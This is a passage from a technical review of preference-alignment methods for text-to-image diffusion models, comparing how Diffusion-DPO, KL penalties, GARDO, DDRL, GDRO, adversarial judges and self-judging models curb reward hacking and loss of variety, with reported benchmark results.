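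In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) illustrate overfitting with a toy dataset of points in eight round clusters. They labeled four clusters as preferred and four as not preferred, then tuned a small diffusion model with Diffusion-DPO. The tuned model didn't reproduce the ideal distribution, and after long training it overfitted and lost some of its variety. They used no reward model, and the labels didn't favor one preferred cluster over another, so training alone can evidently cause a loss of variety.

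Their remedy is to tune only lightly and then strengthen the effect when generating images. At each denoising step, the sampler computes

ε_ref + w · (ε_tuned − ε_ref)

where ε_ref and ε_tuned are the noise predictions of the reference model and the tuned model, and w sets the strength. The formula has the same form as classifier-free guidance. A second version trains one copy of the generator on winners and another on losers, then adds the difference between their predictions to the reference model's prediction. Each copy learns with the ordinary denoising error, so neither is trained to get worse at any image.

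For both versions, Jiang and colleagues report higher reward scores, more variety and images closer to the reference model's than with Diffusion-DPO, all measured automatically. However, over-optimization can return when the strength setting, w, is too high. The reward scores rose until w was about 6 and then fell, though they fell less for models trained for fewer steps. The images also became less natural as w increased.

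### Direct and reward-based training compared

Jiang and colleagues also make a limited comparison with training that involves reward models. They evaluated published versions of SDXL that other groups had tuned. One was tuned with SPO, which trains additional reward models during preference optimization. Diffusion-NPO uses people's dislikes to strengthen guidance, and they group it with the offline methods. The table shows how often each generator beat untuned SDXL on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts.

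| Method | PickScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic score | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.7% | 67.9% | 53.3% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Diffusion-NPO | 58.7% | 69.1% | 52.1% | 37.5% | 53.5% |
| Separate winner and loser copies | 80.0% | 77.1% | 50.9% | 64.9% | 69.8% |
| SPO | 89.4% | 96.0% | 81.8% | 33.3% | 78.8% |

SPO improved the preference and aesthetic scores the most, but its images scored lower on CLIP for prompt match in two-thirds of comparisons. Diffusion-DPO made smaller gains on those scores and also improved on CLIP. This fits the explanation that reward models push a generator further toward attractive images at the expense of the prompt. The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fit this explanation less well. SPO again did worse on CLIP, with a win rate of 38.7% compared with 55.9% for Diffusion-DPO, but it also trailed on PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3. It led only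 on the aesthetic score and, very narrowly, on ImageReward.

The differences could also come from the data and settings, which each group chose for itself when tuning its generator. On SDXL, SPO also changed the preference scores more, so it may have caused more harm there because it optimized the generator more strongly. CLIP scores can be too low for richly detailed images, which may account for part of SPO's low result. Diffusion-NPO did almost as badly on CLIP, so this trade-off can occur without training additional reward models during tuning. A comparison that isolated the effect of the reward model would use the same votes and generator for both kinds of training, and people would check the content of the images as well as their looks.

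The case for direct methods is strongest when training is moderate and uses a fixed set of human votes. No scorer judges new images, so the generator can't learn to exploit one. Training doesn't normalize scores within groups, so near-ties can't turn into strong signals. It also doesn't generate new images, which rules out the excess noise that some online samplers leave behind. Developers can track the error on the winners with almost no extra computation. If this error rises, the margin may be growing for the wrong reason, which a rising reward score wouldn't reveal. In that case, Fu and colleagues recommend reducing the loser's influence.

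Flawed votes and fixed preference datasets that become outdated also affect direct methods. Over-optimization and loss of variety occur with or without a reward model.

Direct methods also add a fault, since they can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected images by getting worse at both. Over-saturated colors may therefore come from a reward model that scores them too highly in two-stage training, or from the loss itself in Diffusion-DPO, even if the voters preferred natural colors. Replacing the reward model with a direct method could then leave the images looking much the same, unless the new loss also keeps the model from getting worse at the preferred images.

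## Corrections that leave the reward model frozen

Developers can keep the reward model frozen and still change how training uses its score. Some methods keep the generator close to familiar images. Others change the score by smoothing it or by adding rewards for qualities the votes don't capture. None of these methods collects new votes on the images the generator makes during training.

### What a KL penalty costs

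The KL penalty is the standard way to keep a generator close to its original version. He et al. measured its effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in pairs of runs that differed only in the penalty. With GenEval as the reward, the score after 2,000 steps was 0.94 without a penalty and 0.81 with β = 0.01. With OCR accuracy as the reward, the score after 600 steps was 0.92 without a penalty and 0.86 with one. The penalty reduced the gain by 42% on GenEval and 18% on OCR, but it also prevented a decline in image quality. PickScore and HPSv3 fell in both runs without a penalty and finished slightly above the untuned generator's scores in both runs with one.

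The penalty slows learning because it applies to good images as well as bad ones. If the reference model rarely makes a correct image, the penalty grows as the generator learns to make it more often. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the same generator to draw between one and nine objects. Before training, it got the number right 28% of the time. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 77% without a penalty, 56% with β = 0.01 and 41% with β = 0.04.

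The penalty probably hurts mostly by slowing training, rather than by lowering the score the generator can eventually reach. If one image scores 0.1 higher than another on GenEval, the exact solution at β = 0.01 multiplies its odds relative to the other's by exp(10), or about 22,000. A penalty this weak would hardly limit GenEval accuracy if training ran to convergence. In DiffusionNFT runs with β = 0.04, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, which supports this explanation.

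But the protection also faded over those extra 800 steps. HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04, and PickScore fell from 22.54 to 21.96, below the untuned generator's 22.40. The penalty thus works partly like early stopping, which would also explain why Yang and colleagues still saw obvious reward hacking after about 1,000 steps with β = 0.01.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO, the method that He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty only to images whose high scores look unjustified. It compares the trained reward with two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. For each scorer, let w be the share of the other images in the batch that an image beats. The measure of suspicion is

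U(x) = w under the trained reward − average w under the other two scorers

Suppose an image beats 90% of the batch on OCR accuracy, but only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on the aesthetic score. Its U is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, where 0.25 is the average of the last two. Another image with the same OCR result that beats 80% and 70% of the batch on the other scorers has a U of 0.15. GARDO starts by penalizing the 10% of images with the highest U, and it raises or lowers this share if U moves outside its recent range.

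GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator after 100 updates, or sooner if the divergence between them passes a threshold. To preserve variety, the third part of the method multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group, which reduces the advantage of near-duplicates. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, because otherwise a bad image could benefit from being unusual.

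The table gives the results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The runs with no penalty or a uniform penalty do not divide by the standard deviation.

| Reward and method | Trained score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
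| GenEval, GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| OCR, no penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| OCR, penalty on all images | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| OCR, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO learned as much as the runs without a penalty and avoided most of their damage, though its HPSv3 score on the GenEval task ended below the untuned generator's. The uniform penalty still gave the best HPSv3 scores on both tasks. The diversity term contributed a good part of GARDO's benefit, but no run in the table separates the effect of the gate from that of the moving reference model.

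A moving reference model also has a risk, because once the generator has picked up a flaw, the next copy contains it and the penalty no longer discourages it. When He and colleagues extended the OCR run from 600 to 1,400 steps, OCR accuracy rose to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60. The decline is slow, but there is no fixed reference model to stop it.

The gate depends on scorers that don't share the trained reward's errors. If all three score the same kind of image too highly, U stays low and the image isn't penalized. The main experiments used OCR accuracy and GenEval, which miss very different flaws from those that ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor miss. He et al. also report better held-out scores on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, a harder case because HPSv2 and ImageReward were both trained on human votes.

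An alternative is to train on the extra scorers directly. When He et al. tried this with a reward made up of 80% OCR accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, OCR accuracy rose much more slowly than under GARDO.

### Anchoring the generator to data

A KL penalty can fail even at full strength if the reference model's predictions are unreliable on images unlike its training data. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trace reward hacking to this weakness. In practice, training computes the penalty by comparing the reference model's noise predictions with the tuned generator's, using noisy images from the generator's own sampling paths. As tuning moves these paths away from the reference model's training data, the two models' predictions may still happen to agree, which keeps the penalty small.

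Ye and colleagues tested a strong penalty, β = 0.1, on Cosmos2.5, a video generator. The divergence leveled off about midway through training, but unrealistic noise textures appeared in the videos later.

Their method, DDRL, measures the penalty on a fixed collection of images or videos instead. It uses the forward KL divergence, KL(data ‖ p_θ), which averages over the data rather than over the generator's outputs. Up to a constant, this divergence equals a weighted denoising error on the data, so the loss for one step becomes roughly

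denoising error on a data image − A · log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where A is the normalized advantage divided by β. The first term is ordinary diffusion training, and the second raises the probability of steps toward high-scoring images. DDRL needs no reference model in memory. ReFL uses a similar anchor.

The theory behind DDRL is less tidy than the algorithm. Simply swapping one KL divergence for the other changes the exact solution, so Ye and colleagues first transform the reward with −exp(−x), which restores p* ∝ p_data · exp(r/β). But the version they ran leaves out this transformation. Without it, and ignoring the normalization within groups, the solution is

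p*(x) = p_data(x) / (μ − r(x)/β)

where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. High-scoring images still become more likely, but not by the exponential factor.

The forward divergence is also the weaker penalty in theory. Suppose half of a tuned generator's images are of a kind that never occurs in the data, and the other half match the data distribution exactly. The ordinary KL penalty, computed exactly with the data distribution as the reference, would be infinite, while the forward divergence would be only log 2, or about 0.69. DDRL's advantage must come from measuring the penalty where the networks are reliable, and perhaps also from stabilizing the weights through continued training on ordinary images.

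The human evaluation of DDRL is unusually large, though most of it concerns video. Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 double-blind comparisons across two sizes of Cosmos2.5, two reward models, and both text-to-video and image-to-video generation. In all eight settings, they preferred DDRL's videos to the untuned generator's, by 4 to 23 percentage points. DanceGRPO often reached higher rewards than DDRL, but the researchers liked its videos less.

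One experiment used images. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on OCR accuracy, with images from the untuned generator as the data.

| Method | OCR accuracy | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward | Votes won minus votes won by DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 | −53.0 points |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 | −22.1 points |
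| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 | 0 |

DDRL gave up about two points of OCR accuracy but maintained the held-out scores. The table shows that DDRL did less damage than the other methods, but it doesn't show whether people preferred its images to the originals because it includes no human comparison with the untuned generator.

Ye and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that takes little compute to check. They found that when a tuned generator's denoising error on the data has risen by more than 10%, most of its outputs show reward hacking.

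### Training on a fixed set of scored images

Another way to keep the generator from searching for overrated images is to have the reward model score a fixed set of images before training begins. *GDRO* generates 16 images per prompt with the untuned generator, scores them once, and then trains on groups of six. Each image has a score r_i and the implicit reward s_i from Diffusion-DPO. The loss compares two sets of probabilities for which image is best:

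q_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ) and p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Training moves p toward the target probabilities q by minimizing −Σ q_i · log p_i. The top image is then removed, the comparison is repeated for the remaining images, and the losses are summed. With τ = 0.05, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give target probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.03%, while scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 give 40%, 33% and 27%. Images with nearly equal scores therefore get similar targets, unlike in methods that divide by the group's standard deviation. With two images and τ close to zero, the loss becomes the Diffusion-DPO loss.

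It also has the same main fault as that loss. In early experiments, the likelihood of even the best image in each group fell, though more slowly than the likelihood of the other images. The final method therefore adds the denoising error on the best image, much as ThermoDPO does for the winner.

On FLUX.1-dev, GDRO reached an OCR accuracy of 0.87 in 30 GPU hours, compared with 60 for Flow-GRPO, and a GenEval score of 0.85 in 68 hours, compared with 250. These figures appear to exclude the time needed to generate the training images. The OCR task uses about 314,000 images (16 for each of 19,653 prompts), so the savings are greatest when developers reuse the images for several runs.

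In a small user study of the OCR results, 21 people looked at 20 sets of images and picked the best of four generators for each of three qualities. "No clear winner" means a tie among the tuned generators.

| Generator | OCR accuracy | Best text | Best match with the prompt | Best overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
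| Flow-GRPO, stopped early | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained longer | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| No clear winner | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

People could hardly distinguish images generated at an OCR accuracy of 0.87 from those at 0.95, so much of Flow-GRPO's later gain seems to have improved only the recognition software's score. *GDRO* gives an example in which correct lettering scored only 0.50 because it was too slanted for the software. At the same OCR accuracy, people chose GDRO's images about twice as often as Flow-GRPO's, so images with equal reward scores can differ greatly in quality.

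GDRO has not removed reward hacking, because the paper's corrected score eventually declined under GDRO too. The best anchor strength also depended on the task, and a setting that worked for GenEval made OCR training collapse. Since the images never change, the generator can't learn to produce anything that the untuned version doesn't already produce. All of these experiments used text recognition and object detection as rewards, so they don't show how GDRO would perform with a reward model fitted to human votes.

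### Smoothing the score

Kim and Sim leave the generator free to move but change the gradient that it follows. They found that reward hacking was worse where HPSv2's score was steep, so their method, RSA-FT, trains on the lowest score in a small neighborhood of each image:

r̃(x, c) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ, c)

For a small radius ρ, this is approximately r minus ρ times the length of the score's gradient. If ρ is 0.01, an image with a score of 0.30 and a gradient of length 5 counts as 0.25, while one with a score of 0.28 and a gradient of length 1 counts as 0.27. The second image now ranks higher because small changes to it affect its score less.

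As in the sharpness measurements, the method takes a single step against the gradient rather than searching the whole neighborhood, then computes the training gradient at the resulting point. A second version does the same with the generator's weights: it estimates the small change that lowers the score most, generates the image again with the changed weights, and uses the resulting gradient to update the original weights. Kim and Sim report that each version reduces reward hacking and that the two work best together.

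The reward model needs no retraining, but each update takes more computation. The first version requires an extra gradient from the reward model. The second requires generating the image and passing the gradient back through the generator twice, which roughly doubles the computation.

Smoothing can remove only errors that depend on small changes in pixels or weights. A reward model that overrates attractive faces will still overrate them after such changes, because no tiny change turns an attractive face into a plain one. RSA-FT should therefore help against fine textures that inflate the score, but much less against broad preferences for certain colors, subjects or styles. It also requires a differentiable reward, like other backpropagation methods.

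### Adding what the votes miss

If a reward model doesn't penalize a fault, the most direct remedy is to add a second reward model that scores it. Hong and colleagues found that HPSv2 couldn't reliably distinguish clean images from malformed ones, so they built ArtifactReward to score such defects, using only about 200 images. When they added it to HPSv2 in training the smaller Janus-Pro generator, GPT-4o's realism rating on WISE rose from 0.45 to 0.58. So few examples can be enough because they isolate the defect, whereas the hundreds of thousands of votes used to train HPSv2 mix it with everything else that people like or dislike.

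Adding rewards together doesn't always help. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* took a recipe published with DiffusionNFT and tested it on FLUX.2-dev. The recipe trains on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds GenEval and OCR accuracy in separate stages. The tuned generator won only 29% of comparisons with the untuned one when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge, and 40% when GPT-5.4 was. Training on PickScore alone gave a higher win rate with both judges.

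A weighted sum of rewards has the same weakness as a single preference score, because a gain in one part can offset a loss in another. Errors that the rewards share add up instead of canceling, which is a risk with PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore because all three are built on CLIP or networks derived from it. The generator can also exploit each narrow reward in a different way, such as by drawing oversized letters to raise OCR accuracy.

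Adding a preference score and a checklist score together did better, at 59% and 56% with the Arena reward model, but it encouraged clutter. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The tuned generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because a clearly visible toy helps pass the checklist.

### The Arena recipe

The Arena researchers therefore combine three scores:

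- **Preference:** the score from the Arena reward model or PickScore.
- **Requested content:** the share of checklist questions that the image passes. A language model wrote about 182,000 questions for the 10,000 training prompts.
- **Constraints:** the share of questions that the image passes about things it should leave out, such as a background when the user asked for none.

Each score is first centered and divided by its standard deviation over the batch, so that the score with the widest range doesn't dominate the total. The three scores then count equally, except that the constraint score applies only to prompts whose wording calls for strict adherence. A prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style allows flowers or a passer-by, and penalizing them would make the pictures emptier. When the researchers applied constraints to every prompt, some backgrounds became flat white.

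A language model classified about 3,100 of the 10,000 prompts as strict. On a sample of 400 evaluation prompts, it agreed with two of the researchers 89.5% of the time about whether a prompt was strict.

The researchers then wrote detectors for garbled text and unwanted photorealism, the two failure patterns from their audit of this generator. The text detector uses a single image, while the style detector compares the image with one from the untuned generator. A language model selects the prompts for each detector in advance.

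If a detector finds a fault, it vetoes any positive preference score:

z̄_pref = z_pref − v · max(z_pref, 0)

Here z_pref is the normalized preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. An image in which the detector finds no fault gets no bonus.

A simplified example shows how this differs from adding a one-point bonus for passing. The values in parentheses are relative to the group's average and determine whether training makes an image more or less likely.

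| Image | Preference score | With a bonus | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, no garbled text | 1.0 | 2.0 (+0.67) | 1.0 (+0.83) |
| Very attractive, garbled text | 1.5 | 1.5 (+0.17) | 0 (−0.17) |
| Dull, no garbled text | −0.5 | 0.5 (−0.83) | −0.5 (−0.67) |

With the bonus, the image with garbled text still scores above average because its looks outweigh the missed bonus, so training reinforces it. Under the veto, no preference score is high enough to make up for the garbled text. The bonus can also reward the generator for avoiding text altogether, whether or not the picture improves.

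The table gives win rates against untuned FLUX.2-dev for each version of the reward. Most have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.025.

| Reward | Gemini: Arena model | Gemini: PickScore | GPT-5.4: Arena model | GPT-5.4: PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and requested content | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| With constraints on all prompts | 0.605 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| With constraints on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
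| With constraints and detectors as a bonus | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| With constraints and detectors as a veto | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Average of the no-detector and veto generators | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

The veto clearly beat the bonus with both preference models and under both judges, and also on 791 prompts from another benchmark, by 0.563 to 0.467. But it didn't beat leaving the detectors out, which gave 0.642 with the Arena reward model, so the veto mainly avoided the harm that the bonus did.

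The detectors did change what the generator was good at. Clean text accounted for 9% of the veto generator's wins and 3% of the wins of the generator trained without detectors. The latter won more often on composition and style. The veto generator clearly lost to the untuned model on 234 prompts and the other generator on 204, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging the two generators' weights combined some of their strengths and gave the highest win rate in all four columns, though some of these leads are within the margin of error.

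Both detectors target faults that people had already found. A new exploit goes undetected until someone examines the images again and writes another detector, which amounts to updating the reward by hand between training runs. The veto also cancels only the preference score, so an image with garbled text can still score highly for containing the requested content, and training may reinforce it.

Another weakness is that the Arena reward model and the judge that answers the checklist and detector questions both use the language model Qwen3.6-27B. If that model fails to detect a defect, every part of the reward may miss it.

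### More votes and a live test

Arena also tested whether a better reward model would help. It ran the recipe with constraints but no detectors, using versions of the reward model from different points in its training.

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate against untuned FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 0.537 |
| About 100,000 | 0.607 |
| About 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

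Most of the gain came from the first tenfold increase in votes, with almost none from the next fivefold increase. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of votes, because the versions trained on fewer votes had less training overall. More votes can't replace the other scores, since the reward model trained on all 5.6 million votes reached only 0.507 when used as the only reward.

The strongest evidence for the combined reward comes from blind votes by users of Arena's public site. FLUX.2-dev scored 1132.8 ± 14 before tuning. The generator trained without detectors scored 1190.3, and the average of the two generators scored 1202.1 ± 13. On the site's Elo scale, the average's 69-point lead over the untuned model corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons, which is between the two language-model judges' estimates of 66% and 57%.

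Ideogram 4 improved less, from 1204 ± 4 to 1223.5 ± 13, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Its training used no detectors.

These votes show that a frozen reward model can improve even a strong generator when other scores limit what training can exploit. They are weaker evidence about prompt adherence, because the voters come from the same site that supplied the reward model's training votes, and Ban and colleagues found that a generator's rank there only roughly indicates how completely its images follow long prompts. Having people check the tuned generator's images against a checklist would show whether the missing objects had returned.

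## What happens when the reward model and the generator are trained together

A frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the generator's images become less like the ones people voted on. If this causes the misaligned images, updating the reward model during training should help. Researchers can do this in three ways. They can collect new votes on the generator's current images and refit the reward model. They can train the reward model to distinguish the generator's images from good example images, which requires no votes. Or they can use a single model that both makes images and judges them.

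### New votes on current images

Refitting the reward model on new votes takes a lot of human labor. Each Arena run used about 173,000 new images, so people could have voted on only a small sample of them.

The evidence for refitting the reward model comes mainly from language models and simulations. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for language models but didn't test their estimate. The closest image experiment is D3PO, in which people judged the current generator's images in every round. D3PO has no reward model to refit, so its results show the value of new human judgments but not of an updated reward model.

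### An adversarial reward

Adversarial training replaces the votes with example images. A network called the discriminator learns to give high scores to the examples and low scores to the generator's images, while the generator learns to raise its own images' scores. With the usual loss, a fully trained discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_ex(x) / [p_ex(x) + p_θ(x)]

where p_ex and p_θ are the probabilities of image x among the examples and among the generator's images. Suppose 10% of the examples are over-saturated, compared with 60% of the generated images. Judging by saturation alone, the discriminator gives an over-saturated image 0.1/0.7, or 0.14, and a natural one 0.9/1.3, or 0.69. Training therefore reduces saturation. Once only 10% of the generated images are over-saturated, both kinds score 0.5 and the pressure stops. A frozen reward model that overrates saturation would keep rewarding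 it however common it became.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, applied this idea to Stable Diffusion 3 and called the method Adv-GRPO. Their example images come from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, which made eight per prompt. One version uses PickScore as the discriminator:

1. The generator makes 16 images for a prompt.
2. PickScore scores these images and the examples.
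3. If the generated images score higher on average, training updates the last two layers of PickScore's image network to favor the examples. The loss is −log R(example) − log[1 − R(generated)], where R is the discriminator's output.
4. The generator receives one score per image, normalized within the group, and takes an ordinary Flow-GRPO step. It receives no gradient from PickScore.

When the generated images score higher on average than the examples, Mao and colleagues treat this as a sign of reward hacking. They report that the generated images scored higher throughout training, so the third step probably took place in most rounds.

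Another version keeps DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, frozen and trains only a small classifier on top of it. The classifier never receives the prompt. It scores one vector for the whole image and several for randomly chosen patches, with weights of 70% and 30%, and takes ten training steps for every generator step.

Twelve experts compared the images, with three judging each pair. When PickScore was the starting reward model, they preferred the image quality of Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO, which kept PickScore frozen, in 70% of comparisons. Both generators had nearly the same PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, up from 21.70 before tuning. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached only 21.84. Updating the discriminator therefore improved the images and kept the higher PickScore.

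But it didn't remove PickScore's bias. The experts preferred Adv-GRPO's images to the untuned generator's on aesthetics in 72.6% of comparisons, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that image quality still tended to decline.

With OCR accuracy as the reward, the experts preferred Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO on aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons. This larger figure isn't evidence for joint training, because the reward stayed fixed. OCR accuracy is computed by a rule that can't be trained on examples, so Mao and colleagues instead added a second fixed score, the CLIP similarity between each generated image and an example. Aesthetics were still slightly worse than before tuning.

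The DINOv2 version did best. The experts preferred its images to the untuned generator's on aesthetics (72.4%), quality and prompt adherence. They also preferred them to images from Flow-GRPO with a fixed DINO similarity score as the reward, on both aesthetics (75.2%) and quality (66.3%). The GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and OCR accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69. These gains may come from more clearly drawn objects and letters, since a classifier that doesn't receive the prompt can't detect that an image shows two dogs when the prompt asked for three.

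The discriminator rewards whatever distinguishes the examples from the generator's images, whether or not people prefer it. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as examples, the generator learned to make anime. An adversarial reward therefore replaces the voters' preferences with those of whoever chooses the examples.

### Frozen and updated judges compared

The PickScore result doesn't isolate the effect of updating, because only the updated version learned from Qwen-Image's pictures. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair test in *FAIL*. They tuned FLUX.1-dev toward 13,000 images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro image generator, one per prompt. Their judge is a small vision-language model that receives both the image and the prompt.

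In the frozen condition, the judge first learned to score Gemini's images above the generator's and then stayed fixed. In the updated condition, a judge with the same architecture kept learning from the generator's current images. Each condition has one version that trains the generator with the judge's gradient and one that uses only its score. UniGenBench and DPG-Bench test prompt adherence.

| Training | Updates | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
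|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 51.84 | 76.74 | 8.71 |
| Imitating Gemini's images only | – | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 |
| Frozen judge, gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 81.65 | 10.18 |
| Frozen judge, gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 80.35 | 8.90 |
| Frozen judge, score only | 50 | 55.81 | 78.68 | 8.03 |
| Online DPO, no judge | 400 | 62.83 | 84.25 | 10.73 |
| Updated judge, gradient | 400 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 |
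| Updated judge, gradient | 800 | 63.38 | 84.55 | 11.17 |
| Updated judge, score only | 400 | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 |

When the reward model was frozen, following its gradient gave a small gain over imitation within 50 updates. That gain had disappeared by update 400, even though the reward kept rising. Scores were still improving at update 800 when the reward model was updated during training, as expected if a stale reward model caused the decline.

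The two conditions differ in other ways, though. The frozen reward model was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and the updated one with a classification loss. The updated runs also mixed Gemini's images into the generator's own batches as perfect examples, which the frozen runs may not have done. An updated reward model is also trained on many more generated images in total. All the measurements are automatic.

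Online DPO uses no judge. It treats every Gemini image as the winner and every image from the current generator as the loser. After 400 updates, it did about as well as the updated judge's gradient, so much of the benefit may come from comparing Gemini images with current generated ones rather than from the judge. The score-only version was roughly two points ahead of online DPO on UniGenBench, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the judge's ability to credit good generated images, whereas online DPO rejects them all.

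Giving the judge access to the prompt made little difference in the score-only version. Replacing the vision-language model with DINOv3, which receives only the image, lowered the UniGenBench score from 64.75 to 64.23. The generator probably learned much of its prompt adherence directly from Gemini's images. Imitation alone accounts for 55% of the UniGenBench gain that the gradient version made by update 800.

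Ma and colleagues also combined the updated judge with a frozen HPSv3 reward. Following HPSv3's gradient alone produced oversaturated images with unnatural fine textures and a UniGenBench score of 58.5. Adding the updated judge reduced these faults and raised the UniGenBench score to 60.9 and the HPSv3 score from 12.21 to 12.94. The updated judge alone scored higher on UniGenBench, at 62.2, so the frozen reward still reduced prompt adherence somewhat. Ma and colleagues describe HPSv3 alone as lowering prompt adherence, but its score was about the same as imitation's, so it was worse than their method but not clearly worse than the starting point.

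Neither *The Image as Its Own Reward* nor *FAIL* compares frozen and updated rewards with everything else equal. A cleaner experiment would start three runs from the same reward model. The first would keep the reward model frozen, and the second would refit it on additional votes about the generator's current images. The third would refit it on the same number of additional votes about old images, to separate the effect of current images from that of more data. People would then judge each run's images on both looks and content.

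Updating an adversarial judge takes little computing time. In the gradient version of *FAIL*, the update took 0.8 seconds of a 53-second training step.

### Generators that judge their own images

Recent unified multimodal models, such as BAGEL, can both generate images and answer questions about them. They often understand images better than they generate them, so several groups have used the understanding part of a model to judge the images from its generating part.

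Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, use the probability of recovering the prompt from the image as the reward. For a prompt with words or word pieces c_1, …, c_L, the reward is

r(x, c) = average over k of log p(c_k | c_1, …, c_{k−1}, x)

If the prompt specifies two cats but the image shows five, the probability of the word "two" drops, which lowers the average. Tuning BAGEL this way, with itself as the judge, raised its GenEval score from 84.0 to 89.5 out of 100. The score reached 88.3 when the judge was a separate vision-language model with 30 billion parameters, and 86.8 when it was one with 235 billion. OmniGen2, another unified model, averaged 79.7 across four tests before tuning, 83.7 after tuning with a separate judge, and 84.9 after tuning with itself as the judge.

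How the model's judgment is converted into a reward matters even more. GenEval fell to 77.7, well below the untuned score, when the reward was the model's 1-to-5 rating of its own images. It was 83.1 when the reward was the probability of "yes" to a question about whether the image showed the prompt. A model that is good at image understanding can therefore still provide a harmful reward. The prompt-recovery reward may also be exploitable, because an image with the prompt written across it might score very highly.

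Huang and colleagues attribute these gains to the judge and generator sharing the same image encoder and pretraining data, which makes the judge well suited to the generator's images from the start. The gains therefore don't show that the judge should learn during training. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) describes a similar approach based on word-by-word scores from the model's understanding part.

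*SRUM* (Jin, Niu et al., 2025) keeps the judge frozen. BAGEL makes the images, its understanding part scores each whole image and the objects in it, and the generator then trains on the saved scores. On T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts with several objects and attributes, BAGEL's overall score rose from 82.2 to 86.6 and its counting score from 70.4 to 78.5. When BAGEL reasoned in words before drawing, the overall score rose from 84.5 to 88.4. A vision-language model did the grading, and older automatic metrics showed smaller gains.

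Other methods train both parts. *SUDER* (2025) uses captioning and drawing to help check each other, since the output of each task can be the input of the other. In *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), the training data changes as each part produces challenges for the other, but two fixed functions score the results.

A self-judging model could also make the same error when it generates an image and when it scores it. If it confuses left and right in both steps, for example, training would reinforce the mistake.

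### How a generator can mislead the judge it trains

When a reward model is trained on the generator's current images, the generator determines what the reward model learns. Casper and colleagues call this auto-induced distribution shift. One danger is that an error in the reward model leads the generator to make fewer of the images that could correct it. Suppose the reward model overrates blurred backgrounds. If half of the generator's images have them, about half of random pairs show one blurred and one sharp background, so votes can correct the error. If 99% have them, only about 2% of pairs do, so collecting more votes adds little information about backgrounds.

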